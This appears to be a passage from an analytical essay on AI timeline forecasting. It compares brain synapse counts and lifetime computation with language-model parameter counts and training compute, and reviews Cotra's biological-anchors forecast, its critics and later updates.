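If the guesses in the last row are right, a frontier run uses more arithmetic than a 30-year lifetime, even at the top of Carlsmith's range. These totals leave out attention, failed experiments and later training on specific tasks, so developing a model takes more arithmetic than they show. But one training run can supply any number of copies, while each person has to learn separately.

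The main difference is the amount of arithmetic per token. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each token of language a person encounters before adulthood. Kimi K2's training used 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, about 15,000 times less. Much of the brain's arithmetic is used for other tasks, such as seeing and moving, but some is used to think about what the person has heard. That may be part of why people learn more from each sentence.

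### Whether training is like a lifetime or like evolution

Judged by what it produces, training is more like a lifetime than like evolution. Evolution passes on a genome of 750 megabytes, while a lifetime of experience sets trillions of synapse strengths and training sets trillions of weights. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes likens the genome to a program's code. In a language model, the counterpart is the fairly short program that defines its layers and training method. Engineers have improved that program through years of trial and error, the closest thing in AI to evolution.

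A training run doesn't correspond exactly to a lifetime, because training starts from random weights and a baby's brain doesn't. Kimi K2 used some of its 15.5 trillion training tokens to learn things that a baby may inherit, such as a tendency to notice the patterns that matter. A trained model can also learn from the text in its context, which is a kind of learning that people do during their lives.

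Byrnes's comparison with a lifetime explicitly assumes that the secret of human intelligence is a learning algorithm. If human intelligence depends more on inherited structure, the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out the computation it took to find that structure, and a developer who lacks it might need much more computation than a brain performs in one lifetime.

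## Forecasts made from brain-sized counts

In 2023 a group of bloggers jokingly proposed measuring language models in bees. A honeybee has about a billion synapses in the part of its brain that most resembles a cortex, so a billion weights would be one "beepower". By this measure, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, matches a hedgehog, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, matches a chinchilla. Other people have used the same kind of count seriously to predict when AI will match human abilities. The best-known forecast, from 2020, gave a median date of about 2050, which now looks too late, mostly for reasons unrelated to the brain.

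### Models ranked by animal

The estimate of a billion synapses for a bee comes from multiplying its roughly 140,000 neurons by 7,000 synapses each, which is the average for the human neocortex and which nobody checked in bees. Nobody has counted a chinchilla's synapses either, so the bloggers used the figure for a rabbit, an animal of about the same size. By these estimates, Kimi K3 has as many parameters as 2,780 bees have synapses. That matches an animal with about 400 million forebrain neurons, roughly a dog.

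Ranking animals and language models by synapse and parameter counts is not a useful guide to ability. A chinchilla can find food and keep its footing on a rock ledge, while PaLM could write an essay, and neither could do what the other does. The ranking can also put language models in the wrong order, since DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters but outperformed Gopher, which has 280 billion.

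In response to the joke, one reader argued seriously that, judging by what current models can do, transformers are ten to a hundred times as efficient per weight as the brain is per synapse, at least when developers train them for a very long time. If Kimi K3 were as capable as the brain, this would follow directly, because the brain has at least 65 synapses for each of the model's weights. Another reader replied that GPT-3 was already at or above human level at its own task, but that brains do other things too.

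A third reader thought that size mattered less than the total computation used in learning, the rate of computation multiplied by the training time. On this view, a small network that trains for a long time can match a large one that trains briefly, if the small one is big enough to begin with. Language models train on far more text than a person ever reads or hears, so a weight may seem to do more than a synapse simply because it has been trained on much more data.

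### How Cotra got from a brain to a date

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing rate. She used that estimate to work out the model's size:

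1. The brain's central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
2. Cotra guessed that the designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain and multiplied by ten. The model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. For reading, that is three or four words.
3. A typical network does 1 to 100 FLOP per weight each time it runs, and it would have to run 0.1 to 10 times per second to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. That makes 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per weight per second, so the model would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ weights.
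4. Cotra chose a value of about 30 FLOP per weight per second, which gives a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ weights.

This is close to the number of synapses in the brain, but the agreement is not independent evidence that a model needs that many weights. Carlsmith's estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the operations each one might need. Cotra then divided the result by the operations per weight, which largely undoes the multiplication.

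The next step was to estimate the cost of training:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of samples

The number of samples grows as the number of weights raised to the power 0.8. The horizon length is the amount of experience the model must go through before its developers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and months for learning a new profession.

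Training compute grows in proportion to the horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. The median number of samples in the report was 22 trillion, according to a reader's comment on her later update. With a horizon of 30 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With a horizon of one year, it takes about a million times as much.

Cotra divided her probability among six "biological anchors", each a different way of using biology to estimate the computation. The table combines her probabilities with the medians in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, a guide to her report.

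| What sets the cost of training | Probability | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity, adjusted upwards | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| A roughly brain-sized model, horizon up to 17 minutes | 20% | 10³² |
| The same, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| The same, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 15% | 10³⁷ |
| A model with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ |
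| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
| More than any of these | 10% | none given |

For the evolutionary figure, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time, each with the computing power of a nematode, or 10,000 FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra then estimated when each amount of computation would become affordable. She assumed that computing prices would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the largest economy. She arrived at an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

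*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* records that the median was 2040 with more aggressive assumptions and 2090 with more conservative ones. When Cotra released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### How the 2050 forecast has fared

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median date earlier, to about 2040. The most important reason was a change in what the model would have to do; there was no new evidence about the size of the brain. Cotra had previously pictured a system able to do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. This narrower task should need a smaller model and a shorter horizon.

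In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the remaining error mainly to Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. Her assumptions implied that effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Algorithms had been improving by a factor of about 3 a year, while Cotra had assumed 1.3. She had based that figure mainly on a study of image classifiers and said she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. With the newer growth figures, Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model gives a date of about 2030.

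The brain estimate had much less influence on the date. Suppose the brain's computing rate were ten times higher. In Cotra's method the model would need 10 times as much arithmetic per second and 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as many samples, so training would cost 63 times as much. At the growth rate Cotra expected, that would delay the forecast by a little over three years, and at the actual rate by less than two. But covering twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance Alexander thinks the forecast had to span, takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one. (All of this assumes steady growth. Once spending reaches a limit, each further factor of ten takes longer.)

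Others think the method itself was unsound. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes how the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected it and expected AI sooner. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) takes Yudkowsky's side and argues that the computation needed for human-level AI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. A chain of rough guesses can work well if each is off by a factor of about two, since five independent errors of that size usually combine to a factor of less than five. It fails if one of the guesses has no connection to reality, and the post gives the nematode figure as an example. Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date. The critic replies that a method that can produce the nematode figure deserves less trust everywhere else.

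The critic has a point about the corrected date of 2030. Alexander says it matches what people now expect, but those expectations could be wrong.

Kimi K3 allows a rougher check. If Moonshot trained it on 25 trillion tokens, training took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year for six years, the same result in 2020 would have taken about 700 times as much compute, or 10²⁸ FLOP. This is the median for the lifetime anchor, which Cotra thought only 5% likely to be right, and it is 10,000 times less than the median for even the shortest horizon. Kimi K3 is not transformative in Cotra's sense, so it doesn't refute the other anchors, but it can do a lot of skilled work with far less training than most of them require.

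A much higher brain estimate can also accompany a much later forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, gave a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI and robots would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to get this figure. The brain estimate mattered mainly in one step, running such an AI for less than $25 an hour, which they gave a 16% chance. If that step were certain, the total would still be 2.5%. Most of their pessimism came from the other nine steps, which include cheap robots, enough chip factories and no war over Taiwan.

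### The case for 10¹⁵ weights or more

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physical Foundation Models* that AI may need to grow far beyond its present size. Because the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and its neurons behave in much more complex ways than artificial ones, they reason that human-level intelligence might require 10¹⁵ weights, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹.

If 10¹¹ neurons shared 10¹⁵ weights equally, each would have 10,000, close to the 8,000 in the smallest network that imitates a rat neuron well. A total of 10¹⁸ would give each neuron 10 million, the size of the earlier seven-layer network, which turned out to be needlessly large. A total of 10²¹ would give each neuron 10 billion, a thousand times as many as that network had. The single-neuron studies therefore support at most the lowest of the three totals.

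Wright and colleagues say they don't know whether AI will need such large models. Their main subject is hardware. A model with 10¹⁸ weights would fill an exabyte of memory at one byte per weight, and reading it once at a trillion bits per second would take about 90 days. They propose building the weights into a physical object instead, such as a block of patterned glass that does the computation as light passes through it. They also give two reasons for building such hardware that don't depend on the brain: people have nearly always found uses for bigger computers, and the same hardware could run today's models on much less energy.

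They ask whether anyone really expects 10¹² weights to be enough. A model of about that size is already enough for some demanding work. Moonshot AI gave several models up to 24 hours to speed up programs for graphics chips. Kimi K3, with 2.78 trillion weights, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 also built a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into instructions for a chip. On the tests the compiler supported, its output ran at least as fast as that of Triton, an established tool. An early version of Kimi K3 did most of the Moonshot team's work of this kind.

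Moonshot ran these tests itself. They suit a model well because a computer can immediately check whether a program runs faster. Kimi K3 met only about half of the grading criteria on Artificial Analysis's long office tasks, which are messier.

Current models are also worse than people at predicting world events. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems. The professionals scored higher in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although the difference in one quarter could have been chance. Those results are old by the standards of AI, but the professionals still rank above every individual system on a more recent leaderboard. More weights or better training might close the gap, but we can't tell which from the scores.

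Developers don't publish the sizes of the strongest models, which severely limits this test. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* gives an estimate of 1 to 2 trillion weights for GPT-5, but it came from asking Anthropic's Claude, which reasoned from GPT-5's price and speed. When a closed model succeeds where Kimi K3 fails, outsiders can't tell whether it has more weights or better training. The public evidence therefore shows what a few trillion weights can do, but very little about what 10 trillion or 100 trillion would add.

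### A size that is enough and a size that is needed

The human brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. If one synapse is equivalent to at most one weight, a network with that many weights could in principle do everything a person can, provided someone found the right design and weight values. If a synapse is equivalent to six weights, the network might need six times as many. Both figures are estimates of a sufficient size, and a smaller network might also work.

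In chess, for example, a forecast that a computer would beat the world champion only once machines were brain-sized would have been decades too late. A grandmaster's brain has more than 10¹⁴ synapses. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 using a hand-designed program in which, as Cotra notes, only some of the settings were learned. It made up for this by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

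The brain may also be larger than a model needs to be. One reader of Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that an animal can't easily get twice as much experience, because it would have to live twice as long. Animals may have evolved more synapses because these helped them learn more from the experience they had. A developer can often train a model on more text instead, so a much smaller model might reach the same skill.

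Another reader objected that learning quickly is a large part of what we mean by intelligence. A small model might match a person's existing skills after reading trillions of words and still be much slower to learn a new one. If so, the size needed depends on whether we want a system that already knows how to do a job or one that can learn a new job as fast as a person. Kimi K3's results are evidence about systems that already know the job, and most of the brain's apparent excess size may be there for fast learning.

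When Kimi K3 completes a task, we know that 2.78 trillion weights are enough for it. But a failure doesn't show that the task needs more weights, because a later model of the same size might succeed. Similarly, a synapse count can't show that human-level ability needs 10¹⁵ weights, because it can't rule out that a smaller model could reach that ability with better training.

### Why matching the brain's count gives no date

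Forecasters can turn these counts into dates by assuming a growth rate. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had about 1 trillion weights in July 2025, and Kimi K3 had 2.78 trillion a year later. A forecast could assume that Moonshot's models will keep growing about 2.8-fold a year, though two models are far too few to establish a trend.

| Count to match | Date |
|---|---|
| Synapses in the language network (3.5–5 trillion) | late 2026 or early 2027 |
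| Synapses in the whole brain, low estimate (1.8 × 10¹⁴) | 2030 |
| 10¹⁵ weights | 2032 |
| 10¹⁸ weights | 2039 |
| 10²¹ weights | 2046 |

The dates span 20 years only because we can choose to count different things, and nothing in particular has to happen on any of them. A network with 1.8 × 10¹⁴ untrained weights can't do anything useful, and training it well would take suitable data, a good method and a lot of money. Models can also improve without growing. Moonshot says that changes to the design, training and data made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computation into ability.

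The brain is still a useful rough starting point because it shows that human-level ability is physically possible with a few hundred trillion adjustable connections, which is close to what engineers can build. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy found Cotra's forecast the most informative one available in 2021. But he didn't think it could pinpoint the most likely year, and noted that a breakthrough in algorithms could bring transformative AI much sooner. Epoch AI similarly suggests treating the forecast as a soft upper limit on the date, since training one enormous model is an unusually crude way to build transformative AI.

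Without other evidence, a forecaster might reasonably have started with an estimate of 10¹⁴ weights, give or take several orders of magnitude. Models can now do hours of skilled work with a few trillion weights, so forecasts should rely much less on that estimate than on the models' own record.

Forecasters have largely switched to using that record. Many now use a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) builds on these task lengths. In three months, one of its forecasters moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Cotra, who now works at METR, also had to revise her view, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January predictions about software engineering already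 looked much too conservative a month later.
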